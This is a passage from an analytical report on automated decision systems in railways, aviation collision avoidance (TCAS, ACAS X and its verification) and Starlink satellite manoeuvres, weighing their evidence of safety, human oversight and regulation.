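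Half is a poor result for a railway, although the test was deliberately severe. All trains moved at the same constant speed, which put about 64 on the network at once, compared with a peak of about 46 when speeds varied. With only 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planning method got more of them to their destinations than the learned controller did.

Methods that don't use learning remain strong competitors. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) had trains reserve track a short time ahead and settled conflicts by fixed rules, including one that prevents any train from waiting forever. This method succeeded in all five of their scenarios, but they compared it with a weak baseline, and the scenarios differ from the tests that Castagna and colleagues used. Like the learned controllers, it has not yet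 handled real signalling or a real timetable.

Germany has gone further with ADA-PMB, a dispatching assistant that uses an optimiser. DB InfraGO, which runs most of the country's rail network, has been testing it on live traffic since 2020. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain that the company decided against relying on machine learning alone because it must treat competing train companies fairly, and a learned model's choices would be hard to explain or to prove optimal.

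The assistant takes a snapshot of the traffic and searches for up to 60 seconds for the plan with the least delay, taking train priorities into account. The optimiser also calculates a limit that no plan can beat, and the assistant discards any result that might be more than 10% worse than the optimum. A learned model speeds up the search by suggesting speed profiles for some trains. A bad suggestion may waste time, but it cannot cause the optimiser to accept a plan that breaks the written constraints.

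A dispatcher who agrees with a recommendation telephones the signaller, who checks that it is safe and carries it out. *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (Richta, 2025) reports that staff around Frankfurt followed 7,183 recommendations about merging trains and did not follow 3,048. The 30% rejection rate suggests that people there still make the decisions.

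Richta estimates that trains that ran as recommended gained an average of about 100 seconds against the timetable. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn gives the improvement as "up to" 100 seconds, which is a weaker claim. Staff chose which recommendations to follow, so some of the gain may come from easier situations. A trial that switched the assistant on and off at random times would give a better estimate.

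The task force reported in March 2026 that Germany was using AI for dispatching only in pilots, and it expects a wider rollout in stages from early 2027. On the line between Munich and Lindau, signallers began using the assistant in 2025 on stretches that no dispatcher watches. One fewer person can catch a bad recommendation there, but the interlocking still checks every route.

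## Aircraft: collision avoidance and air traffic control

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as a train can. When two aircraft come too close, the last safeguard against a collision is an escape manoeuvre, which usually has to be chosen in less than a minute. Since the 1990s an algorithm has chosen that manoeuvre, but human controllers still direct ordinary traffic.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. Planners design routes that keep traffic apart, for example by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. Air traffic controllers then separate aircraft by instructing pilots. If both layers fail, an on-board system tells the pilot how to avoid a collision. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970 because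 of better radar, better procedures and the on-board systems.

### How TCAS chooses a climb or a descent

Large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It follows rules that engineers wrote by hand:

1. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it first warns the pilot of traffic and then, if the threat grows, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to change or limit the climb or descent.
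3. To choose the direction, it calculates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*. It picks whichever leaves more vertical space.
4. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation.

With these assumptions, an aircraft in level flight that climbs at 1,500 feet a minute takes about 23 seconds to gain 400 feet. If the other aircraft descends in the same way, the two are 400 feet apart after about 15 seconds. The two systems must choose opposite directions to save this time.

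Two identical collision avoidance systems might both select a climb, so they coordinate using each aircraft's unique transponder address. The system on the aircraft with the lower address selects first. It sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the other may then select only a compatible advisory. If both select clashing directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address has to reverse its advisory.

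TCAS is formally advisory because the pilot still flies the manoeuvre. But pilots have to follow its advice and have only seconds to do so, so in practice TCAS determines the manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. But the air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they did. The second crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the aircraft collided.

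The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but their plan depended on both crews following it. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected that one crew was not complying and reversed the other's advisory. Engineers later changed the logic to handle this situation.

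Under current procedures, pilots must follow a collision avoidance advisory even if it contradicts the controller. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to separate it from others.

This order of precedence makes sense because the advisories are coordinated between the aircraft, while the controller may not know what they are. The pilots' half of the rule matters more because a controller can still issue a conflicting instruction before hearing the crew's report. Both crews must also apply the same rule, because advisories that are safe when both crews follow them can send the aircraft towards each other if one crew follows the controller instead. In any system with two sources of commands, an assessor should check which one takes priority and whether staff practise handling conflicts between them.

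### How ACAS X works

TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of its advisories came during normal procedures with no collision risk, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues. Its rules are hard to change because each change can have effects elsewhere, and *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) notes that the justification for some of the rules has been lost.

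The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and also runs the country's air traffic control, therefore sponsored a successor called ACAS X. Its engineers do not write the escape rules. They describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and an optimiser works out the best advisory for every situation in advance. The description has four parts:

- **States.** In the airliner version, a state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they are too close horizontally. Reducing all the horizontal motion to this one time keeps the problem small enough to solve.
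- **Actions.** The system can issue one of 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute", or report that no action is needed.
- **Movement.** The model gives the probability of each next state after each action. It includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays in the pilot's response.
- **Costs.** A near-collision has a very large cost. Issuing an advisory has a small one, as does strengthening or reversing it.

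The optimiser then uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For each state *s* and action *a*, it calculates

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the action, *P* is the probability of moving to the next state *s′*, and *V(s′)* is the lowest expected cost from that state on. Once the algorithm has computed *Q* for every action in a state, it takes the smallest value as that state's *V* and uses it to calculate *Q* for the step before.

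A much smaller problem, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The other aircraft flies level, and we measure our aircraft's height in steps above or below it. If they are at the same height when time runs out, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Each advisory carries a penalty of 100. Without an advisory, our aircraft has a 50% chance of staying at its height, a 25% chance of drifting one step up and a 25% chance of drifting one step down. With an advisory, it moves one step in the advised direction 80% of the time and otherwise stays at its height.

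The calculation starts with the last move. At the same height, doing nothing costs 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and climbing costs 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 300, so the best cost is 300. One step above, the best cost is 100, because climbing costs 100 and removes the risk.

One move earlier, at the same height, waiting leads half the time to a state with a cost of 300 and half the time to one with a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 200. Climbing immediately has an expected cost of 100 + 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 240. The table lists the remaining costs, and those for heights below the other aircraft mirror those for heights above it.

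| Moves left | Our height | Do nothing | Climb | Descend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | 500 | 300 | 300 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | One step above | 250 | 100 | 900 | Climb |
| 1 | Two steps above | 0 | 100 | 100 | Do nothing |
| 2 | Same | 200 | 240 | 240 | Do nothing |
| 2 | One step above | 125 | 120 | 360 | Climb |
| 2 | Two steps above | 25 | 100 | 180 | Do nothing |

With two moves left, the best choice is to climb if the aircraft is one step above the other, but to wait if they are at the same height. This looks backwards, but waiting works because the aircraft may drift up or down by itself, and the next advisory can then continue in that direction. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

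The result depends on the penalties chosen. If an advisory carried a penalty of 50, the penalty would be 140 for climbing immediately and 150 for waiting, so the system would alert earlier. Choosing the penalties is therefore a safety decision. For ACAS X, tuning them took 15 months of repeated simulation and adjustment.

### Acting when the position is uncertain

The table gives costs for exact states, but sensors are imperfect. Bearings are especially hard to measure, and altitude reports are rounded. ACAS X therefore tracks each aircraft as a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages their costs weighted by those probabilities.

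Suppose one move is left in the small example, with a 60% chance that our aircraft is at the same height as the other aircraft and a 40% chance that it is one step above. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220 for climbing, 400 for doing nothing and 540 for descending, so the system advises climbing.

ACAS X repeats this calculation every second and adds costs during flight for factors the table leaves out. For example, it can penalise descending near the ground. It coordinates with other aircraft in the same way. If the other aircraft has sent "do not climb", every climbing advisory gets a very large extra cost. When several aircraft are nearby, the system calculates the costs for each one separately and picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

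Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs or descents. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn to their own right or both to their own left. An aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When paths cross, the best combination of turns is less clear. ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, uses a second optimised table to choose the coordination message.

### Which versions use a neural network

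Descriptions of ACAS X often confuse its versions or call it machine learning. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes it to machine learning, but its developers describe using dynamic programming on a model they wrote. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that ACAS X can direct aircraft sideways, which only some versions can do.

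| System | Intended aircraft | Advice | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Airliners and other large aircraft | Vertical | Hand-written rules |
| ACAS Xa | The same | Vertical | Optimised table |
| ACAS Xu and sXu | Larger and small uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Optimised tables |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and similar aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Optimised tables |
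| Research versions of ACAS Xu | None in service | Horizontal | Neural networks that imitate the tables |

The tables for ACAS Xu take up too much memory, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed training small neural networks to reproduce them. It reported that the networks performed as well as the tables in simulation. A network that imitates a table is a learned controller, so it needs different evidence of safety, even if the table is already certified.

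### Testing the logic in simulated encounters

Engineers measure collision avoidance mainly by the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

A near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision.

Engineers estimate the ratio by simulating many encounters. The US models draw on nine months of radar tracks and reproduce statistical patterns in them, such as aircraft flying faster at higher altitudes. Near-collisions are rare even in simulation, so engineers often simulate a higher share of dangerous encounters and correct for this when they calculate the ratio. They also use machine learning to search for likely failures.

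In tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, the risk ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for an early ACAS X, about 46% lower. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a later version reduced near-collisions by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. This range is more informative than any single figure because the benefit depends on the traffic.

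The early version did worse than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, where it gave 38% more advisories because its designers had not included such approaches in the model. An optimiser finds the best advice for the traffic in its model, and that advice may be poor for other traffic.

Flight tests can also reveal such gaps, although they cover far fewer encounters. The team behind ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and then had airline pilots use the system in normal service for nine months. That trial led to changes in the traffic warnings and in how the system tracked other aircraft.

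### Proofs and their counterexamples

Simulation can miss a rare combination of speeds and positions, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used mathematical proof in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each advisory, they defined a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near-collision. They proved this with software that checks mathematical arguments about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion and discrete decisions. They then compared the advice in the ACAS X table with the safe regions.

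No system could pass such a check in every state, because every advisory fails when two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height and are too close to manoeuvre. The researchers therefore counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advice did not meet the conditions and another advisory would have met them.

In a longer paper on the same proof, Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648 billion combinations stored in the table of a development version, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They found roughly 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force. Many were harmless because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. When the researchers allowed for one later advisory, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumptions about pilots, or at most 0.14% of the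 table. Some of these states may almost never occur in real traffic, so this percentage is not a probability of failure.

In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 600 feet above ours and descending at 1,500 feet a minute, while ours is climbing at 1,980. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, they cross in height well before then, and ours passes about 560 feet above the other. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If our pilot levels off promptly, the other aircraft descends 500 feet while ours rises nearly 70, which leaves them about 30 feet apart. The advice would therefore cause a near-collision unless a later advisory corrected it.

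The development team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it. This is reassuring about the team's tests and suggests that the proof was finding real problems.

The proof assumes perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight. The comparison covers only the points stored in the table, although in flight ACAS X also calculates values between them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption about straight flight by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may make the worst possible move. It proves that the pilot can still avoid a near-collision from certain starting positions, provided that the other aircraft's acceleration stays within a limit. Without such a limit, a more agile aircraft could always catch the pilot's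 aircraft.

### Checking the networks for ACAS Xu

The proposed networks became one of the first test cases for neural network verification, in which a program tries to prove that no input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. For example, the program might check that the network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookup tables with five of the 45 networks in a widely used set. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the tables called for no action, but only 57% to 70% of the time when they called for a turn. A single average would hide the lower agreement on turns, because most states need no action.

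A network that differs from the table may still avoid the collision, for example by advising a gentle left turn where the table advises a sharp one. This could explain the good simulation results from 2018. But the evidence for a certified table does not automatically apply to a network that replaces it, because the two differ so often in the cases that matter most.

Boniol and colleagues also tested ten properties that researchers had earlier verified on some of the networks, and four failed on at least one of the tables themselves. Either the tables contain unwanted behaviour or the properties misdescribe what the system should do. A proof cannot show which is the case, so aviation experts have to review the properties as carefully as the software.

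The memory problem may be solvable without a neural network. Boniol and colleagues stored the decisions in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions that merges repeated patterns. This reduced each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB and preserved every decision exactly. The diagram keeps only the best action, not the costs, so it cannot yet handle several other aircraft at once.

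### Air traffic control remains with people

Controllers have a much broader task than TCAS and ACAS X. They give pilots headings, altitudes and clearances, put arrivals in order and plan around weather. According to Scientific American, a controller's airspace can range from a few cubic miles around a busy airport to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude. Tower controllers still watch the runways by eye, and some record aircraft movements on paper.

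The FAA's main AI project in this area, Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories (SMART), combines airline schedules with FAA data to find congestion and conflicts in advance. Travel Tomorrow reported in April 2026 that, according to Transport Secretary Sean Duffy, controllers could make a small change to a flight path one and a half to two hours before a conflict, compared with about 15 minutes now. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence are competing to build the software, and the FAA expects a first version in 2027.

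When CBS News asked Duffy about replacing controllers and letting AI manage the airspace, he answered "hell no". Two of the companies similarly told POLITICO that SMART would not take over the second-by-second decisions that keep aircraft apart (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*).

SMART is therefore an advisory planner, and most of its mistakes should cause delay rather than danger. But if the FAA schedules too many flights through a sector because SMART wrongly predicts that they will fit, the controller has to deal with the excess, which could be dangerous. An assessor should check that limits on traffic per controller do not depend on SMART being right.

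Digital towers, which replace or supplement the view from the window with cameras around the airfield, bring AI closer to immediate decisions. At Heathrow, NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, has tested a system called Aimee, which follows aircraft on video, uses transcripts of radio calls and alerts the controller to possible conflicts. For example, it can check that an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. Tests have also taken place at Changi Airport in Singapore. The controller decides what to do, although the developers have suggested that Aimee might eventually give instructions itself.

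### Europe's rules for learned systems

EASA divides AI in aviation into four levels. Level 0 systems analyse information with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, as Aimee does. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

These levels cover more than machine learning. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) also counts search and optimisation methods as AI, so ACAS X could qualify even though none of it was learned from data. Classifying a system as AI therefore does little to establish what evidence it needs.

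For systems that do learn, EASA has developed "learning assurance", which adds evidence about the data and the training to the usual evidence about software. The main steps can be illustrated with a model that warns when a runway is not clear:

1. Define what the model must do and where it will work, including the runways, lighting and weather.
2. Collect and label data, and show that it represents those conditions. If Heathrow's fog is missing from the data, for example, the evidence does not cover fog.
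3. Control the training process, and record which data and settings produced which version of the model.
4. Test the model on new data, and check that small disturbances, such as rain on a camera, do not change its answers unduly.
5. Link the measured errors to the safety assessment. If the model misses an aircraft, someone has to show what else would prevent a collision.
6. Monitor the model in service, and repeat the relevant steps when the airport or the model changes.

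If engineers compress the model to fit a smaller computer, they should also test the compressed version, as the ACAS Xu networks illustrate. Even then, tests alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that the most critical functions need, as the calculation for trains showed. A learned model is therefore easier to approve where another protection catches its mistakes. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by aviation organisations, which may need no approval of their own if someone fully and independently checks their output.

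EASA is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

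EASA's June 2026 concept paper is guidance, and it goes further than the proposed rules by covering Level 3 and reinforcement learning. A developer can use it to prepare evidence for a highly automated system, but the requirements are likely to change.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's roadmap starts from existing aviation rules and adds new methods only where those rules are inadequate. It excludes the ethics of AI, which EASA's proposal covers. It states that industry has no accepted method for assuring the safety of AI, and recommends starting with low-risk uses to gain experience.

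Its most useful distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Engineers can test a fixed model and install the same version on every aircraft. If a model keeps learning, the evidence from before its release may no longer apply. Two aircraft that started with identical software may also come to behave differently, which would be a serious problem for coordination.

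The FAA also warns against describing AI as a colleague or a copilot, because this makes it less clear who is responsible. Under its roadmap, the designer is responsible for the system's behaviour unless the law makes someone else responsible.

Both regulators want to be involved early. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues explain in *HUCAN* that a team may have to redesign its system if it considers certification only at the end. Their European research project proposes repeated assessments from the first design onwards, covering topics such as safety, human factors and liability. However, it offers no new methods for learning assurance and still needs trials on more cases.

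### Whether to automate further

The best argument for more automation is that people cannot watch everything. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American reports that warnings appeared on the controllers' screens at least 20 seconds before the collision, and that the controllers tried to alert both aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS worked as intended, but its design did not cover this situation well enough to prevent the collision. A system that found such conflicts earlier would give controllers more time, and it would not tire during a long shift.

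Critics doubt that automation would cope with unusual emergencies. John Leahy, a former chief pilot at British Airways, told Scientific American that automation could make things worse, and the flight instructor Shem Malmquist warned that people become less vigilant when they depend on it. Better models may handle emergencies better, but they could also make people less vigilant, since there is less reason to stay alert when a system rarely fails. If an automated controller failed at a busy time, people would have to take over traffic already in the air, perhaps more than they could handle.

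An automated controller would need strong safety evidence of its own, even with TCAS or ACAS X as a backup. Collision avoidance only reduces the risk from each conflict, whereas a railway interlocking blocks every conflicting route. Suppose that, without TCAS, conflicts would cause one collision in 10 million flight hours. A 62-fold reduction makes that one in 620 million. If an automated controller allowed ten times as many conflicts, the rate would be one in 62 million, even with TCAS working just as well.

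Small private aircraft offer a more immediate opportunity for collision avoidance. In the United States, general aviation has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for airliners. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lack of collision avoidance equipment in these aircraft. Extending tested collision avoidance logic to more small aircraft would probably be easier to justify than automating a control tower, although they climb more slowly than airliners and would need different advisories.

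## Satellites: automatic avoidance between operators who share little data

Two airliners on a collision course can coordinate opposite manoeuvres within seconds. Satellite operators usually have hours or days, but no binding rule determines which satellite should move. They often decide this by email, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026), and some do not publish where their satellites are going.

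The largest satellite fleet is Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs to provide internet access. It has more than 10,000 satellites, which avoid collisions without prior human approval. They use orbit calculations, planning software and a fixed threshold for collision probability. SpaceX does not mention machine learning in its descriptions of the system.

### From tracking to a thruster burn

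Collision avoidance takes six steps:

1. Radars and other sensors measure where objects are. Operators usually know the positions of their own satellites more precisely.
2. Software projects each orbit forward and estimates the uncertainty. Operators can add their planned burns and publish the result, called an ephemeris.
3. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares these trajectories with its catalogue of other objects.
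4. If two objects will pass close together, the squadron sends a warning through its website, Space-Track. The warning gives both predicted positions and their uncertainties.
5. The operator, or the satellite, calculates the probability of a collision.
6. If the probability is too high, the satellite fires its thrusters to change its path.

Starlink satellites carry out the last two steps themselves. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by Hejduk, Miller and other NASA and SpaceX engineers, explains how. SpaceX obtains warnings about everything in a large volume around each satellite's path, so the satellite can also check alternative paths. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and looks 48 hours ahead. If the risk is too high, it changes its plan until it finds a safe one, then sends the new plan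 to the ground. It usually fires its thruster within about five hours of settling the plan.

Many other organisations leave avoidance decisions to analysts who are on call around the clock, as the German space agency DLR describes on its page *Collision avoidance*. SpaceX also keeps people on call, mainly to oversee its automatic system and answer other operators.

### Why many manoeuvres avoid nothing

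The calculated probability depends heavily on the quality of the tracking. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, a rough formula is

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²),

where *R* is the distance between centres at which the objects touch, *d* is the predicted miss distance and *σ* is the uncertainty. Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *d* is 1 km.

| Uncertainty | Collision probability |
|---|---|
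| 200 m | About 1 in 200 million |
| 1 km | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 20 km | About 1 in 8 million |

Starlink satellites move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. Here they would move only in the middle case, although the predicted miss distance is the same in all three. Better tracking would often show that no move is needed. Very poor tracking also gives a low probability, because the other object could be almost anywhere. An assessor should therefore ask for the uncertainty in the predicted positions as well as the probability. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance, which may trigger a move in some of the poorly tracked cases.

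Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). He blames air drag, which changes with space weather and is hard to predict.

The low trigger makes unnecessary burns inevitable. If every approach were exactly at the trigger, satellites would make about 3.3 million burns to prevent one collision. This can still be a sensible policy if burns have little downside, but each one uses propellant. Oktenli (2026) points out in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that each burn also makes other operators' forecasts out of date.

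### SpaceX's July 2026 filing

SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator, the FCC, that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 47 an hour. Automation is needed mainly because there are so many decisions. A person could easily approve one manoeuvre in the hours available, but a single person approving all of them would have 76 seconds for each.

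Operators usually make an avoidance manoeuvre when the chance of collision reaches 1 in 10,000, so Starlink's trigger is more than 300 times as sensitive. SpaceX previously used 1 in 100,000, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*. Starlink's count of avoidance manoeuvres has roughly quadrupled from 50,666 in the second half of 2024, a figure reported in Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). But a larger fleet and a lower trigger both raise the count, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the orbits have become.

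In 22 further events, a satellite did not reduce the risk to its target.

| Cause | Events | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Poor predictions of the other object's path | 14 | Inconsistent radar tracking in 12 cases, an inaccurate ephemeris in one, and a manoeuvring Russian satellite with no ephemeris in one |
| Gap in screening after a launch | 5 | Three involved satellites from one Chinese launch |
| Space-Track outage | 3 | Warnings arrived too late for a burn |

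That is about one miss for every 9,400 successful manoeuvres. SpaceX attributes none of the misses to its onboard software. The record is useful because few other operators publish one. However, it does not give the risk that remained in each event and cannot include approaches that nobody detected.

The launch gap arises because the required launch screening ends before the squadron has catalogued the new satellites. The gap can last from a day to several weeks. SpaceX releases its own satellites into sparsely used orbits at around 300 km, arranges temporary catalogue numbers in advance and uploads their trajectories within hours. Other operators could do most of this now.

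The Space-Track outage is a common-cause failure because it can cut many satellites off from new warnings at once. They can keep checking their paths against old warnings, but those become less accurate by the hour. An assessor should ask how long the fleet can operate this way and what it does after that. Oktenli argues that a system's authority to manoeuvre should shrink as its data gets older. But a satellite cannot stop and wait, so the operator has to decide in advance which burns it may still make on old data.

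A second source of warnings would also help. The US Commerce Department is building a civilian service, TraCSS, which will initially run alongside Space-Track, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*. SpaceX's own system, Stargaze, tracks objects with the star cameras on the company's satellites. SpaceX opened it to outside operators in August 2026, as SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reported. A backup is most valuable if it makes its own measurements, because two services that use the same radar data will share its errors.

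### Does the remaining risk add up?

Hugh Lewis, a space sustainability researcher at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the probability of collision to about one in a million. He argues that even a risk this small becomes serious when a fleet takes it often enough.

If a fleet makes *N* manoeuvres a year and each leaves a collision risk *p*, it can expect *Np* collisions a year, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−Np). In *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*, Bela reports 148,696 manoeuvres for the previous half-year, which brings the year's total to 355,848.

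| Risk left after each manoeuvre | Expected collisions a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.36 | 30% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The first row fits badly with Starlink's trigger, because a satellite left with a risk of one in a million would still be at more than three times the trigger and should move again. The second row is closer to an upper limit, except for manoeuvres that miss their target and risks that emerge late. The third row applies if every approach starts just above the trigger and each manoeuvre cuts the risk by the factor of about 32 that NASA recommends. The true average probably lies between the last two rows, but SpaceX does not publish it.

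A stronger argument from Lewis concerns approaches that never trigger a manoeuvre. In *Safety Considerations for Large Constellations of Satellites*, Lewis and Skelton simulated a fleet of 36,000 satellites. When the trigger was a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, there was about one catastrophic collision a year involving working satellites. Lowering the trigger to 1 in a million cut this to about 0.2 a year, but raised each satellite's manoeuvres from about 17 a year to 36. Most of the collisions came from approaches below the trigger, including one with a calculated probability of 1 in 13 million.

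These results are uncertain because the researchers ran each of these simulations only four times and their method takes the highest probability that fits each approach. They acknowledge that the remaining risk may partly be an artefact of the modelling, as the FCC has argued.

With their corrections, Starlink had about 534,000 close approaches in 2022, with an average collision risk of about one in a million after manoeuvres. That gives 0.52 expected collisions, or a 41% chance of at least one that year. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of no collisions from 2022 to 2025 would have been about 12%. By early December 2026, no one had reported a Starlink satellite hitting a tracked object. This is weak evidence that the estimate is too high, and the lower trigger may also have reduced the risk.

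The July filing was still SpaceX's latest in early December, with the next one due around the end of the month. We can learn little about automatic avoidance from other recent events in orbit. *A dead Soviet satellite just broke apart in orbit (again)* (Tingley, 2026) describes the break-up of a satellite that could not have manoeuvred, and *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit* (Wall, 2026) reports a deliberate Chinese weapon test.

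### When both satellites move

Suppose two automatic satellites are about to meet, and each plans its manoeuvre on the assumption that the other will hold its course. If both climb by 500 metres, they will be at the same height again and may collide, even though each plan was safe against the other's published path. This is the corridor problem from the start of this report, except that neither side can see the other move.

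Slow screening makes this worse. A Starlink satellite may start a burn within five hours of settling its plan, but the squadron screens trajectories only every eight hours, so the other operator may learn of the burn too late. Hejduk and colleagues concluded that existing arrangements could not resolve an encounter between two such fleets. Agreeing on which satellite will move is not enough either, because the other might still make a routine burn to keep its place in the fleet.

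Something similar may have happened in 2021, when China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlink satellites. According to Astronomy, the Starlink satellite also appears to have moved in one of the two encounters. The United States disputed that the satellites had come so close (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Operators may therefore disagree on whether there is any danger, and a rule about who moves has to cover that case too.

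### Rules for who moves

The simplest rule is for one operator to make every avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX does this under an agreement with NASA, which announces its own planned burns at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to them. This works for two fleets, but it would be hard to extend to several large ones that all need to move at short notice.

SpaceX has a different arrangement with some operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits. The passing satellite is responsible for moving early, and the Starlink satellite is responsible for moving later if there is still a risk. This keeps them from moving at the same time and means the Starlink satellite can make up for a failure by the other. But the Starlink satellite needs accurate information about what the other one did, or it may respond to a path the other has already left.

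NASA and SpaceX have also developed a more flexible method, in which operators send their trajectories to a shared screening service. The service warns both operators of a dangerous approach, and either can claim or refuse responsibility for moving. An operator that claims responsibility must submit a new trajectory that passes the screening before the case is closed. The designers rejected a rule that whoever submitted a conflicting trajectory last would have to move, because it would penalise operators for updating their data often.

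NASA reports that, in a test, one of its four Starling satellites accepted responsibility for avoiding a Starlink satellite, planned its own manoeuvre and resolved the close approach. This shows that the method can work between two cooperative operators, but it is much weaker evidence that it would work on a busy day with many operators, some of whom might wait in the hope that the other side will move. Hejduk and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that licensing authorities audit who moved and who refused.

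### Sharing trajectories

All of these rules depend on operators knowing each other's plans. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator did not share its trajectory. They were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart, but five hours beforehand the other satellite manoeuvred, cutting the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour.

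SpaceX suggests that a system requiring human approval might have failed. An analyst on call could plausibly have approved one burn within five hours, so the eight-hour screening cycle seems a greater danger than the approval step. Neither would have mattered much if the other operator had published its plan.

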